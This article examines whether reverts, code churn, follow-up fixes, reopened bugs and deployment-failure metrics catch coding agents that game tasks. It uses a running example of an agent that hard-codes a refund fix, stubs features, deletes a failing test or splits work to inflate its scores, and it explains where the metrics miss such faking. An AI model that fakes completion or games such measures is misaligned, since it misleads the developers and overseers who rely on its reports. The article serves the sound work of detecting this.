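- code that did not do its job correctly (22.13%)
- poorly written code (17.71%)
- trouble with dependencies, the outside software that a project relies on (12.47%)

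Of these categories, incorrect code fits gaming best. It includes hard-coded refunds and stubs that return "email sent", but also honest mistakes in calculations. Overly elaborate code fits badly because the agent has done more than anyone wanted, and gaming usually means doing less. Dependency problems and poor code quality are mostly ordinary faults, although a reviewer could describe a weakened test as a quality issue. The share of gamed work among these reverts could therefore be well below 22%. The categories alone cannot establish the share, because they describe what was wrong with the code, and gaming also depends on how the agent got its work to appear successful.

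In Gupta's data, Devin had the highest revert rate, even though Greptile's reviews flagged most types of bug less often in its code than in people's. Gupta guesses that Devin sometimes completes the wrong task, but the data could not confirm this. Devin could do so because it misunderstood the task or because it gamed it, and a developer might revert the change in either case.

Gamed changes also differ in how likely they are to be reverted. A stub for a new feature is a good candidate for a revert because the shop loses no working code when it is removed. A change that deleted a test is also a good candidate, if someone notices, because reverting it restores the test. A fake bug fix is more likely to be followed by a real fix than reverted. If the developer does revert pull request 412, GitHub's default text gives its number but no reason. Unless the developer adds one, the record looks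 the same whether the problem was a hard-coded refund or a change of design.

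## Does code churn separate bad work from ordinary editing?

Code churn is much more common than reverts, so it gives a team more data. But much of that data has nothing to do with failure, because developers also change recently added lines when they extend a feature, rename a variable or run a code formatter.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) traces the worry about churn in AI-written code to GitClear, a company that analyses code histories. GitClear reported that the share of lines reverted or updated within two weeks of being written rose as AI assistants spread. If the same were true of coding agents, their code would be "disposable", merged quickly and soon replaced. Studies that follow agents' code after the merge disagree about whether this happens, partly because they measure churn differently.

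### One pull request, four scores

Suppose pull request 412 adds 100 lines to the shop's refund file. One of them is the fake fix, and the other 99 print a refund receipt and work well. Three later commits touch the file:

- On day 4, a colleague adds a function for gift cards and leaves all 100 lines alone.
- On day 15, a formatting program changes the indentation of 30 receipt lines.
- On day 60, a developer replaces the fake fix with a real calculation and labels the commit a bug fix.

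| Measure | Score | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone else edit the file within 7 days? | Yes | The gift-card function |
| Follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, over 90 days | 3 | All three commits |
| Added lines still unchanged after 90 days | 69% | The formatting and the bug fix |
| Added lines that a corrective change ended within 90 days | 1% | The bug fix |

The first score would be the same if the agent had fixed the refunds properly. The repair on day 60 is the only event related to gaming, and it lowers line survival from 70% to 69%. Only the last measure separates that repair from the other edits, and it depends on the developer having labelled the commit correctly.

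Churn rates in real code vary widely with the unit measured. In 215 public projects, Rahman and colleagues found that later commits had modified 34.5% of the lines that people added, 44.8% of the blocks of consecutive lines, and 88.2% of the files, all for the same pull requests over the same period. A file usually contains many people's work, so an edit to it often has nothing to do with the change under study.

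### Files that someone edits again

Gupta applied the first measure to pull requests from Greptile's customers. A pull request counted as churned if a different author modified one of its files in a later pull request within seven days. The rate was 5.7% for Codex, 8.1% for Claude, 8.8% for Cursor's background agents, 10.0% for people and 13.5% for Devin. Codex and Claude also had lower revert rates than people, and Devin had a higher one. Cursor's agents had a higher revert rate than people but less churn. The figures cover about 40% of merged pull requests, because Greptile does not store the changes and Gupta knew only which files its reviewer had commented on. Gupta calls line survival the "gold-standard" signal but could not compute it.

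Gupta excluded later edits by the same author because they are usually planned steps in a larger piece of work. This is sensible for ordinary development, but it can hide repairs. Fewer than 1% of the pull requests in Gupta's data named a bot as their author, so most agents seem to work under a developer's account. If that developer later repairs the hard-coded refund, the repair does not count because the author is the same. Devin can open pull requests under its own account, and the developer's repair would then count. This might explain part of Devin's higher rate, though Gupta does not say how the comparison handled such accounts.

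Kraishan counted follow-up commits to each pull request's most-changed file over 90 days and divided the count by the size of the pull request. Claude Code had the lowest churn, with a median of 0.5 commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. Copilot and Cursor were also below the human level, and Codex and Devin were close to it.

Most of Claude Code's advantage in churn score comes from dividing follow-up commits by the size of the pull request. Its median pull request changed 495 lines, and the median human one changed 52. With two or three follow-up commits each, they would score roughly 0.5 and 5 commits per 100 changed lines. Kraishan found only a negligible difference between Claude Code and people before dividing by size. An agent could therefore lower its churn score by writing more code than the task needs.

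### Lines that stay unchanged

In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Claude Code. They collected about 112,000 pull requests from June to August 2025, made by people and by five agents (Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules). They sampled 1,560 commits per group from the merged pull requests, usually the first commit in each, and checked whether the added lines were unchanged three days, one week and three weeks later.

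Human commits kept all their lines more often than any agent's commits at every interval, and nearly half were fully intact after three days. The differences were statistically significant but small. Agents also had higher median churn, with Claude Code's the highest.

Size affects this comparison too, but in the other direction. A commit of 400 lines has many more chances to lose a line than a commit of 60, so it is less likely to keep every line. Claude Code's median pull request in this sample had 376 changed lines, compared with about 60 for people. The churn rate also counts new lines that someone adds to the same files, so extending a feature raises it. Measurement starts at the first commit instead of the merge, so some of the rework may have happened during review, before anyone had counted the task as finished.

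Popescu and colleagues did not examine why the lines changed. They suggest that formatting, documentation and style may explain Claude Code's high churn, and leave bug fixes and new features for later research. Their results show that agents' code changed somewhat more in its first weeks, but not that it was worse.

### Hazard ratios and competing reasons

Line survival is hard to compare when lines differ in age, because a line merged in May has had more time to change than one merged in November. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, deals with this by comparing lines of the same age. Lines still unchanged when the study ends are right-censored, meaning they count as unchanged up to that date, with no assumption about what happens to them afterwards.

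The result is usually a hazard ratio. Suppose that on a given day, people or agents modify 10 of every 10,000 human-written lines that were intact that morning. A hazard ratio of 1.5 means they modify 15 of every 10,000 intact agent-written lines of the same age. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If the confidence interval includes 1, the data do not establish a difference.

A hazard ratio for all modifications counts a bug fix and an indentation change equally. Researchers can calculate a separate ratio for each reason, but a line can end only once. If the formatting program had changed the fake refund line on day 15, the agent's line would be recorded as ending for style reasons. The bug fix on day 60 would then end a line attributed to whoever ran the formatter, so no correction would be recorded against the agent's change.

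Analysts commonly handle such competing reasons in two ways. They can stop following a line when it ends for another reason, and estimate how fast corrections come among the lines that remain. Or they can use the Fine-Gray model, which keeps the line in the group as one that can no longer be corrected, so the results reflect how many lines end in a correction. The Fine-Gray model will show fewer corrections for a team that often reformats its code, even if the code has just as many bugs.

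### Similar churn, more corrections

Xia and Miller used both methods on commits that 182 public projects merged between May 2025 and May 2026. They chose projects in which agents and people both contributed regularly, and identified agents' commits by names, email addresses and signatures. For every added line, a program replayed the later changes to the project and updated the line's position as code moved around it. It recorded any later commit that touched the line, then checked the result with Git's blame command, which shows the commit that last changed each line.

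A classifier sorted the commits by purpose, using the types of file they changed and the words in their messages. A language model classified the unclear cases. The study compared agent lines with human lines in the same project, adjusting for file type.

| How the line ended | Hazard ratio, agents against people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any modification | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
| Any correction | 1.49 | 1.05–2.12 |
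| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06–2.16 |
| Security fix | 1.20 | 0.82–1.75 |
| Revert | 1.42 | 0.57–3.54 |
| Style or formatting (Fine-Gray) | 0.48 | 0.33–0.68 |
| Build or configuration (Fine-Gray) | 0.58 | 0.34–0.99 |
| Merge, release or version change (Fine-Gray) | 0.28 | 0.16–0.51 |

Overall churn did not clearly differ, but corrections came about 49% faster for agents' lines. The Fine-Gray estimate for corrections was similar, at 1.46. The lower ends of both intervals are close to 1, so the true difference could be very small.

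The two findings are compatible because bug fixes are a small part of churn. After 180 days, bug fixes had modified or deleted 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. By the end of the study, commits of all kinds had modified or deleted about 24.2% of agents' lines and 34.4% of people's, though agents' lines were younger on average, which probably explains part of that gap. A dashboard that shows only total churn would therefore not reveal the agents' higher rate of bug fixes, especially since their lines have fewer formatting and release changes.

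Xia and Miller also looked at whole projects month by month. When agents' share of the code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. The increase was similar for commits by people alone, so people made some of the extra repairs themselves.

The difference between agents and people varied widely across projects. Xia and Miller tested six possible explanations in 177 of the projects and found a clear association only with the share of pull requests merged without review. For each 10-percentage-point increase in that share, the hazard ratio for agents' lines was about 6% higher. An increase from 0% to 100% would multiply the ratio by 1.75 (1.01 to 3.04).

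This could be because reviewers catch gamed or faulty work before the merge, but projects that skip review may also rewrite their code more freely. The outcome includes every kind of modification, not just corrections, and the review rate covers all the project's pull requests, including people's. The six characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation. Xia and Miller also link weak testing to a higher ratio, but in their table, projects that change more test files have the higher ratio, and that result is not significant.

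### One dataset, 88 analyses

In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues asked how much such results depend on the method. They reanalyzed the code from *Will It Survive?*, about 854,000 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in the AIDev dataset. In the earlier study, agents' lines had changed more slowly than people's (a hazard ratio of 0.83) when every pull request had equal weight. The difference was not significant when every line had equal weight instead.

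This time they ran 88 versions of the analysis. Each combined a way of tracking lines of code, a unit to count, a definition of modification, and a choice of whether to compare code across all projects or only within the same project. Half compared people with Devin, an agent that developers give whole tasks. The other half compared people with four agents that developers supervise more closely: Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code.

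For Devin, the answer depended mostly on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. If a single commit reformats 5,000 lines, those lines all changed because of one decision, and treating them as 5,000 independent pieces of evidence makes the result look far too certain. Clustering the errors by repository corrects for this by allowing lines in the same project to change together.

When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of the 22 comparisons across projects found that Devin's code changed sooner than people's, but only 3 did when they clustered errors by repository. About a third of random shuffles of the pull requests' authorship labels produced at least that many such results. In one version of the analysis, clustering widened the confidence interval for Devin's hazard ratio from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89.

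The researchers found no difference between Devin's code and people's in any of the 22 comparisons within projects. With only 31 projects containing both, they could reliably detect only differences of about threefold or more, so this result does not show that Devin's code lasts as long as people's.

Devin's hazard ratio depended on the unit of analysis. It was 0.90 when each line counted once, 1.19 when each pull request counted once, and 1.56 when each block of lines counted once. One pull request lowered the per-line ratio. It added 36,537 lines, 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the study, and later commits modified only 4.8% of the lines it added. Without that pull request, the per-line ratio would have been 1.42.

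The results for the supervised agents were steadier. With clustered errors, their code lasted significantly longer than people's in 13 of 22 comparisons across projects and 11 of 22 within them. Fewer than one in a hundred random shuffles matched this result. In 42 of the 44 estimates, the agents' code lasted longer. Most of the effect came from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change at any given time than human lines in the same projects. The other three agents, taken individually, showed no clear difference from people.

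Rahman and colleagues also applied approximate versions of other researchers' methods to their own data. Using Kraishan's measure, they found no difference for any agent once they accounted for the project. Using a version of Popescu and colleagues' measure within projects, they found a difference only for Copilot, whose code lasted longer. They found no clear difference in overall churn for all agents together, which agrees with Xia and Miller's result.

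Some churn figures also include changes that never happened. In a hand-checked sample, a program that tracked lines by their position in the file was right in only 35.9% of the cases where it reported a modification, often mistaking a moved line or a renamed file for a rewrite. A program that tracked the line itself was right in 98.7%. Of the real changes to a line's content, 18.8% altered only whitespace.

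### When is a change a correction?

Xia and Miller's result on corrective commits avoids the main problem with the Devin findings, because they compared code within projects and clustered their standard errors by repository. But it depends on a classifier to identify which commits are corrections.

Rahman and colleagues tested keyword rules and language models as classifiers on 5,303 commits that modified the code in their study. They compared both with hand labels for 618 commits, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The keyword rules scored 0.38. The language models scored about 0.7, close to the 0.68 between two human raters.

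One commit, whose message began with "fix:" and described a style update, only restyled 128 lines that Devin had written so that an automatic check would pass. The keyword rules classified it as a correction, while two of the three language models classified it as an improvement. The keyword rules also indicated that people and agents modified Devin's code for different reasons than they modified human code, but none of the language models' results confirmed this.

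After adjusting for the language models' mistakes, the researchers estimated that about 24% of the commits that modified code were corrections, whether the code came from Devin, the supervised agents or people. They also calculated Xia and Miller's corrective hazard ratio on their own data, and got 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models. The estimated effect reversed direction when the labels changed, though neither ratio was statistically significant.

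This does not refute Xia and Miller. Their classifier used a language model for unclear cases and agreed with human labels much better, with a kappa of 0.94, although on only 100 commits. Their data are newer and cover different projects. But commits that restyle code but are labelled "fix" could produce the pattern they found, with fewer style changes and more corrections to agents' lines. A larger hand-checked sample, with separate error rates for agents' and people's code, would show whether this labelling affects the result. For now, the finding that agents' code needs more corrections is plausible but not settled.

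### Gamed work in the churn figures

Code that nobody uses can score as high on line survival as code that developers leave alone because it works. If the shop stops offering discount codes, the fake refund line could stay in the file for years and count as durable. So could a stub for a feature that no customer has tried.

High churn may only mean that a team merges early and often. A developer who ships a refund page in five small steps may rewrite part of the previous step each time, and every rewrite counts as churn. Agents also work this way. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 commits in which Devin modified its own merged code and found that 14 were part of the original work. Seven of these continued the same feature or fix, and seven were the next item in a series of similar tasks.

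Only churn that a classifier marks as corrective is relevant to false completion, because it suggests that the earlier code did not work as intended. Corrective churn also includes fixes for ordinary bugs. Even if Xia and Miller's estimate is right, it does not show that the extra 13 bug-fixed lines per 1,000 were gamed, because their data do not include what the agents claimed or which checks the agents ran.

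Line counts also weight fakes by their size rather than by the harm they do. Removing the lookup table from the fake compiler in SpecBench would delete roughly 2,900 lines. Fixing the hard-coded refund would change only one line, even if the shop had been paying out the wrong amount for months.

Line-survival studies can miss gaming that adds no lines, because they track the lines that a change adds. An agent that deletes a failing comparison from a test may add nothing. If a developer later restores the comparison, it counts as a new human line, and none of the agent's lines is changed or removed. The studies can also miss omitted requirements. If an agent leaves out discount handling, for example, a developer may later add it beside the agent's code without changing any of that code, and the commit message will probably describe a new feature.

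## Do follow-up fixes and reopened bugs catch work falsely reported as done?

Follow-up fixes and reopened bugs are more direct evidence than general churn that work reported as done was unfinished. If a developer replaces the hard-coded refund in pull request 412 with a real calculation, the fix shows that 412 did not complete the task. Reopening the refund bug report contradicts the earlier claim that the bug was resolved. Like reverts, though, neither measure separates honest mistakes from faked results.

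### Matching fixes to changes

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for follow-up fixes to 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents and 5,044 by people. All came from public projects in the AIDev dataset with at least 500 stars. A later pull request had to pass four filters to count as a candidate fix:

- It joined the same project's code within 30 days after the original.
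- AIDev classifies it as a fix.
- It edits at least one file that the original also edited.
- At least one of the shared files is not boilerplate, such as a changelog or an automatically generated file, because nearly every pull request changes those.

The researchers could observe the full 30 days for 4,505 of the agents' pull requests, and 22.9% of these had a candidate fix. But a candidate may be unrelated to the original pull request. If a colleague fixes a gift-card bug in the shop's refund file a week after pull request 412, that fix passes all four filters.

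Two of the researchers labelled 50 pairs of pull requests by hand, judging whether the later one directly fixed the earlier one, and agreed on 45. Claude Opus 4.8 then labelled the other 4,716 pairs. Only 4.5% of the agents' pull requests had a verified fix, and about four in five of those with a candidate fix had no verified one. A researcher checked a new sample of 60 pairs that the model had marked as direct fixes and found that 54 were correct. Adjusting for this error lowers the rate to about 4.1%. A company that links bug fixes to earlier changes by shared files alone would blame many changes that needed no repair.

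The definition of a direct fix suits fake bug fixes well because it covers wrong or incomplete behaviour that the original pull request "introduced or left behind", and a hard-coded refund leaves the old bug behind. The definition may miss omitted requirements, because adding the missing part later may look like an extension, which the researchers did not count.

The search also misses repairs made in a different file, in a pull request with another label, or more than 30 days later, so Takerngsaksiri and colleagues treat their rates as minimums.

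### Agents' changes needed more repairs

The human pull requests in the data end a month before the agents' do, so the researchers cut both groups off at 28 June 2025. Within 30 days, 3.68% of the agents' merged pull requests (74 of 2,012) had a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of the human ones (95 of 4,063).

Some projects may fix bugs more often than others, so the researchers also compared agents and people within the 218 projects that had both. The odds of a fix, meaning the number of pull requests with a fix divided by the number without one, were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Because fixes are rare, an agent's change was roughly 1.6 times as likely to need one. Xia and Miller's finding on corrective churn is consistent with this.

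The true difference could be small, since the interval starts at 1.10. The result is also mainly about Codex and Devin. Nearly all of the agents' 74 cases must come from these two, because the June cut-off left only four Cursor pull requests and no verified fixes for Copilot, and Claude Code had few pull requests in the data.

The gap between the two rates is about 13 extra repairs per 1,000 merged changes. As with Xia and Miller's corrections, the data do not show how many of the faulty changes were gamed.

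### One refund, two successes

Of the 263 verified fixes to agents' work, the agent that did the original work opened 69.6%, people opened 27.4%, and other agents or bots opened 3.0%. People opened 89.1% of the fixes to people's work. The agents also wrote most of the code in the fixes they opened. Excluding Codex, whose commits usually carry a developer's name, 76.4% of these pull requests contained only commits by agents.

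The 69.6% may be too high because the human pull requests end on 28 June and the agents' on 30 July, so the data omit any repairs people made in the last month. This matters most for Copilot, which opened 95% of the fixes to its own work, because all of those fixes followed changes merged after late May. For Codex the share was 59.2%.

"The same agent" here means the same product, possibly in a different session or version. The data show who opened the repair but not who found the fault, so a developer may have seen the wrong refund and told the agent to try again.

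A dashboard that counts every merged pull request as a completed task will count a repair too, just as it counts a revert. Once the agent has repaired its own fake fix, the shop's ledger has two lines:

| Date | Merged pull request | Tasks completed by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 412: Fix refunds for discounted orders | 1 |
| 12 March | 431: Correct the refund amount | 2 |

The shop has one working refund fix but has recorded two completed tasks. If it also converts completed work into human-equivalent hours, it credits the agent with hours for both tasks, which is more than the agent would have received for fixing the refunds properly on 3 March.

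This can reverse a comparison between agents. If one agent completes 100 tasks at the first attempt and another needs 20 repairs to complete the same 100, the dashboard shows 100 tasks for the first agent and 120 for the second. In the data from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the inflation would be modest, at about four same-agent repairs per 100 merged pull requests, although that figure is also a minimum.

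The shop could avoid double counting by recording that 431 corrects 412 and taking 412 off the total, but someone has to make that link. Sometimes the later pull request names the earlier one. Khemissi and colleagues, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, searched for such references and found that more than half of those from one agent's pull request to another's were corrective. A repair that doesn't name the original has to be found by comparing the code.

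Counting resolved bug reports instead of pull requests also helps, if each report counts only once. If every closure counts, a report that someone closes, reopens and closes again counts as two successes. An agent could also game the repair. If pull request 431 only adds a second hard-coded order number, the ledger still shows two completed tasks, but the shop has no working fix.

### How often do bugs reopen?

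No published study appears to have measured how often bugs reopen after an agent's fix. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) covers an earlier stage. It examines whether maintainers merged 8,106 pull requests in which agents attempted fixes, and why some were closed without being merged. The research on reopened bugs is older and covers people's work.

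*Studying re-opened bugs in open source software* (Shihab, Ihara and colleagues, 2012) covers three large projects, the programming tool Eclipse, the Apache web server and the office suite OpenOffice. *Supplementary Bug Fixes vs. Re-opened Bugs* (An, Khomh and Adams, 2014) covers five, including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. For *Revisiting reopened bugs in open source software systems*, Tagra, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected closed bugs from 589 projects.

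| Study | Projects | Bugs | Share reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shihab and colleagues | Eclipse | 1,530 | 16.1% |
| Shihab and colleagues | Apache web server | 14,359 | 6.5% |
| Shihab and colleagues | OpenOffice | 40,173 | 26.3% |
| An and colleagues | Five projects | 122,858 | 5.3–13.7% |
| Tagra and colleagues | 589 projects | 413,780 | 6.1% |

Part of this variation comes from how researchers select bugs. Shihab and colleagues and An and colleagues included only bugs they could link to a code change, while Tagra and colleagues included any closed bug. A company that wants to know whether agents raise its own rate should therefore compare agents' fixes with people's in the same tracker.

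### Why bugs reopen

Many reopened bugs have nothing to do with a failed fix. Tagra and colleagues read the histories of 370 reopened bugs and sorted them by reason:

- In 41.6% of cases, the patch (the code written to fix the bug) did not work properly.
- In 13.0%, the patch caused trouble when it joined the rest of the code, for example by making other tests fail.
- In 24.3%, someone only wanted to update the report, for instance to correct the version number. Some trackers don't allow this while a bug is closed.
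- In 14.1%, a developer had misjudged the bug, for example by closing it as a duplicate of a different one.
- In the remaining 7.0%, nobody gave a reason.

The sample came from 47 projects in which 5.3% of bugs were reopened. If the sample is typical of those projects, only about 2.9% of their bugs were reopened because of the patch or its integration.

Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues surveyed 358 Microsoft employees with long experience of Windows bugs for *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened* (2012). The most common reasons they gave for reopening involved bugs that are hard to reproduce. A developer tries once, sees nothing wrong and closes the report without claiming a fix, then a tester finds reliable steps and reopens it. Testers also reopen bugs by mistake when the version they are testing does not yet contain the fix.

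A reopened bug may really have been fixed when the developer marked it as fixed. The survey answers about such bugs mostly described regressions, in which a bug returns after a fix. Sometimes the first fix is incomplete, and sometimes a later change overwrites a good one. If an agent repairs the refunds correctly in January and a colleague's change undoes the repair in March, the reopened report would wrongly make it look as if the agent's work had failed.

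A stricter count would therefore include a bug only if someone closed it as fixed, someone else reopened it because the problem remained, and the second repair changed code written for the first. The hard-coded refund would meet all three conditions if customer service reopened the report, but so would an honest fix that missed a rare case.

### Which bugs are likely to reopen?

Researchers have tried to predict which bugs would reopen from the information available when they were first closed. Shihab and colleagues found that the best predictor was comment text in Eclipse and OpenOffice, and the bug's last status in Apache. Bugs that developers had dismissed as duplicates, invalid or impossible to reproduce were among the most likely to reopen.

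Tagra and colleagues later found a flaw in the Apache data. For some bugs the "last status" was already "reopened", so the model's input already contained the answer. They built new models for their 47 projects, and in only 16 did they reach what they considered an acceptable score, 0.7, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The chance of reopening also depends on who found the bug. Zimmermann and colleagues could not publish Microsoft's reopening rates, but they reported each group's rate relative to the average. Bugs that customers found were 1.33 times as likely to reopen as the average bug in Windows Vista, and 1.12 times as likely in Windows 7. For bugs found by code analysis tools, the figures were 0.52 and 0.73. The researchers suggest that these bugs may be easier to fix, and that there is no human reporter to object when a developer decides not to fix one.

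In both versions of Windows, bugs were less likely to be reopened when the person who reported them had little or no record of getting bugs fixed than when that person had a poor record. The researchers think people with little or no record may lack the confidence to object. A lack of objections could also distort a company's figures for agents. If agents mostly work on bugs reported by automatic scanners, their fixes may have a low reopening rate because nobody is waiting for the result.

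### Second fixes without a reopening

Bugs often get follow-up fixes without being reopened. An and colleagues found that 10.3% to 26.9% of bugs, depending on the project, had more than one fixing commit, and only 21.6% to 33.8% of those had ever been reopened. In Mozilla, 6,511 bugs had more than one fixing commit, and 1,928 of them had been reopened.

Some of the extra commits were probably planned steps in a single repair, so not every one is a sign of failure. In other cases, a developer may notice the fault and fix it without reopening the bug report. A company that tracks only reopened bugs will miss those fixes.

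Conversely, the researchers found only one fixing commit for between 33% and 57.5% of the reopened bugs. Developers had closed many of these bugs without fixing them. In other cases, the researchers may have missed a commit because its message did not mention the bug's number.

### Failed fixes that never count as reopened

A customer who still gets the wrong refund may file a new report instead of reopening the old one, possibly because they can't reopen it. According to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, people with read access can reopen only the issues they closed themselves. Members with the more senior triage role can close and reopen issues in general, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Roles for project GitHub repositories*. If merging pull request 412 closed the refund report automatically, the customer who filed it may have to leave a comment or file a new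 report.

Some developers would rather file a new ticket than reopen an old one. One Microsoft employee surveyed by Zimmermann and colleagues wanted every bug to be final once a fix was in, because repeated reopening makes the history hard to follow. A team with this policy would have a reopening rate of zero however many of its fixes failed. The new ticket can also get closed by mistake. If someone marks the customer's second report as a duplicate of the first, which is already closed, the tracker shows no open bug while the shop still pays out the wrong amount. To catch this, the team would have to check whether new reports describe bugs it has supposedly fixed.

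Customers who receive too much have little reason to complain, and others may stop using the shop or ask their bank for the money instead of writing again.

In the process Shihab and colleagues describe, another developer or a tester verifies a fix before the bug is closed. The team may skip that check when a merge closes the report automatically or the agent closes it. A fake fix that a tester would have sent back within the hour then goes unnoticed until a customer complains.

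Bots also close reports of problems that nobody has fixed. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (2026) examined reports about problems such as unreadable colours and poor support for screen readers. Automated accounts had closed 73.8% of the reports about Claude Code, after a median of 29.4 days, possibly under rules for closing inactive reports. Only 11.3% of the closed reports were labelled "completed", and according to the study, even that label does not establish that the problem was fixed. These bots are not coding agents, and closing a report for inactivity is not a claim to have solved the problem.

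Such closures can still make a team's fixes look better. Suppose developers and agents resolve 100 bugs and users reopen 10 of them, a reopen rate of 10%. If a bot then closes another 100 inactive reports and nobody reopens them, the rate falls to 5%, although the same number of fixes failed.

*Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) notes that only some projects have a "reopened" status. Where the status exists, it lasts only until someone changes it. If customer service reopens the refund report on Monday and the agent closes it again on Tuesday, a list of currently reopened bugs will not include it on Wednesday. An and colleagues avoided this problem by searching each bug's full history for reopenings.

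## What do change failure rate and incident counts register?

The change failure rate and the incident count depend on how the running service behaves, so they can register a gamed change that nobody suspected, whereas a bug report reopens only if somebody disputes the fix. The two metrics register such a change only if it breaks the service in a way that an alarm or a rush of complaints quickly reveals, and many kinds of gaming break nothing visible.

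### Loud failures and quiet ones

Suppose an agent has to add a payment provider to the shop's checkout. It leaves a stub where the code should charge the customer's card, and it tests the checkout against a mock, so every test passes. Within minutes of the deployment, customers choose the new provider, the stub stops with an error, and the checkout page crashes. An alarm goes off, and the engineer on call restores the previous version and logs an incident. The gamed change has raised both the change failure rate and the incident count on the day it went live.

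The hard-coded refund raises neither the change failure rate nor the incident count, because the page loads normally and no alarm goes off. When the accountant finds the wrong payments two months later, the developers will probably include the fix in the next scheduled release, which counts as another successful deployment.

A missing feature rarely counts as a failure or an incident, because the service is no worse than before. A weakened test does no damage until faulty code gets past it, and the failure then counts against the deployment that included that code.

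The deployment rework rate could include the refund error if the team corrected it with an unplanned deployment. In DORA's 2025 survey, 47% of respondents put their rework rate above 16%, while 38% put their change failure rate that high. The comparison is loose because the first rate is a share of deployments and the second is a share of changes, but it is consistent with teams often making urgent repairs to services that never went down.

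An engineer writing for LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, recalls reviews in which every number was green but the people running the system were still nervous.

Even gamed changes that crash the service are hard to detect from the change failure rate. Suppose a team makes 1,000 deployments of one change each, and 30 fail because of honest mistakes. Agents gamed another 20 changes, two of which crash the service, so the rate is 3.2% instead of 3.0%. The number of failures would typically vary by about five between sets of 1,000 deployments by chance alone, so the extra two would not stand out.

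### Ten changes in one deployment

The change failure rate also depends on how many changes a team deploys at once. If each change independently has a probability *p* of breaking the service, a deployment of *n* changes fails with this probability:

P(deployment fails) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each change independently has a 3% chance of causing a failure, a deployment of one change fails 3% of the time. A deployment of ten changes fails about 26% of the time, because the chance that all ten are sound is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%.

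| Changes per deployment | Deployments needed for 1,000 changes | Change failure rate | Expected failed deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |
| 5 | 200 | 14% | 28 |
| 10 | 100 | 26% | 26 |
| 20 | 50 | 46% | 23 |

The quality of the work is the same in every row, averaging 30 bad changes per 1,000. The number of failed deployments falls slightly as batches grow, because two bad changes in the same deployment count as one failure.

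A team can make its changes more reliable without lowering its change failure rate. If the shop halves the failure rate of its individual changes to 1.5% but doubles its batches from ten to twenty, its change failure rate stays at 26%. Real changes are not fully independent, since two that work separately can conflict when deployed together, but larger batches still tend to fail more often. A company whose agents double the number of merged changes while it still deploys every Tuesday should expect a higher change failure rate, whether or not the agents gamed anything.

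### More changes, more incidents

An incident count often isn't divided by the number of changes merged. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month and 2% of them cause an incident. With coding agents, it merges 3,000 a month and 1.5% cause one. Each change is now less likely to cause an incident, but the engineers on call have 45 incidents a month to handle instead of 20.

The incident rate per change is a better measure of the quality of agents' work than the incident count, but it is easy to distort. If an agent splits one piece of work into three pull requests, the number of changes triples while the number of faults stays the same, so the rate falls by two thirds.

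Real companies have also reported large increases in the number of changes they merge. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled, and the company adapted its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, according to InfoQ. In the interview *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026), the journalist quotes Anthropic's own figures of around 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 in September. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in publicising such growth. To keep its number of failures constant, it would have had to cut the failure rate per change to about a twelfth of its May level.

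Better controls can also raise the measured rates. If Spotify's engineers can roll back more easily, they may do so for faults they would once have tolerated until the next release. Each such rollback counts as a failed deployment, although customers are better off.

### Survey answers from DORA

The best-known findings on AI and failed deployments come from DORA's surveys and are associations between answers, not counts of failures. In 2024, respondents who used more AI tended to report slower and less stable delivery. HashiCorp's *AI is making developers faster, but at a cost* gives the differences as 7.2% for stability and 1.5% for throughput, the speed and volume of delivery. HashiCorp, which sells infrastructure management software, presents the fall in stability as a problem that needs solving.

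A year later, the association with throughput had turned positive but the association with stability was still negative, according to *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025). Harvey and DeBellis argue that a larger volume of changes leads to instability in organisations without strong automated tests, good version control and fast feedback. Harvey told TechTarget it was no surprise that throughput improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

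However, 59% of respondents in the same survey thought that AI had improved the quality of their code, and only 10% thought it had made it worse. Both results can be true if the code looks good to the person who accepts it but fails later, or if the code is no worse but larger batches cause more failed deployments. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

The survey also has little to do with coding agents. In mid-2025, 61% of respondents had never used AI in "agent mode", in which it works in the background and may change code without direct oversight. The results therefore mostly describe people who used code suggestions or asked a chatbot, and they are a poor guide to companies where agents now write most of the code.

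The answers are also coarse. Respondents chose a band for their change failure rate, such as 2–4%, 4–8% or 8–16%, and each band is about twice as wide as the one below it. A team whose rate rose from 9% to 15% would have given the same answer both times.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development*, published in spring 2026, describes a "J-curve" in which a company that adopts AI becomes less productive and less stable at first, then improves. DORA attributes the dip to the work of learning the tools, checking more generated code, and adapting tests and approvals to the extra volume. It recommends watching the change failure rate during the dip as part of an early warning system. Such a warning would catch the crashing checkout but not the wrong refunds.

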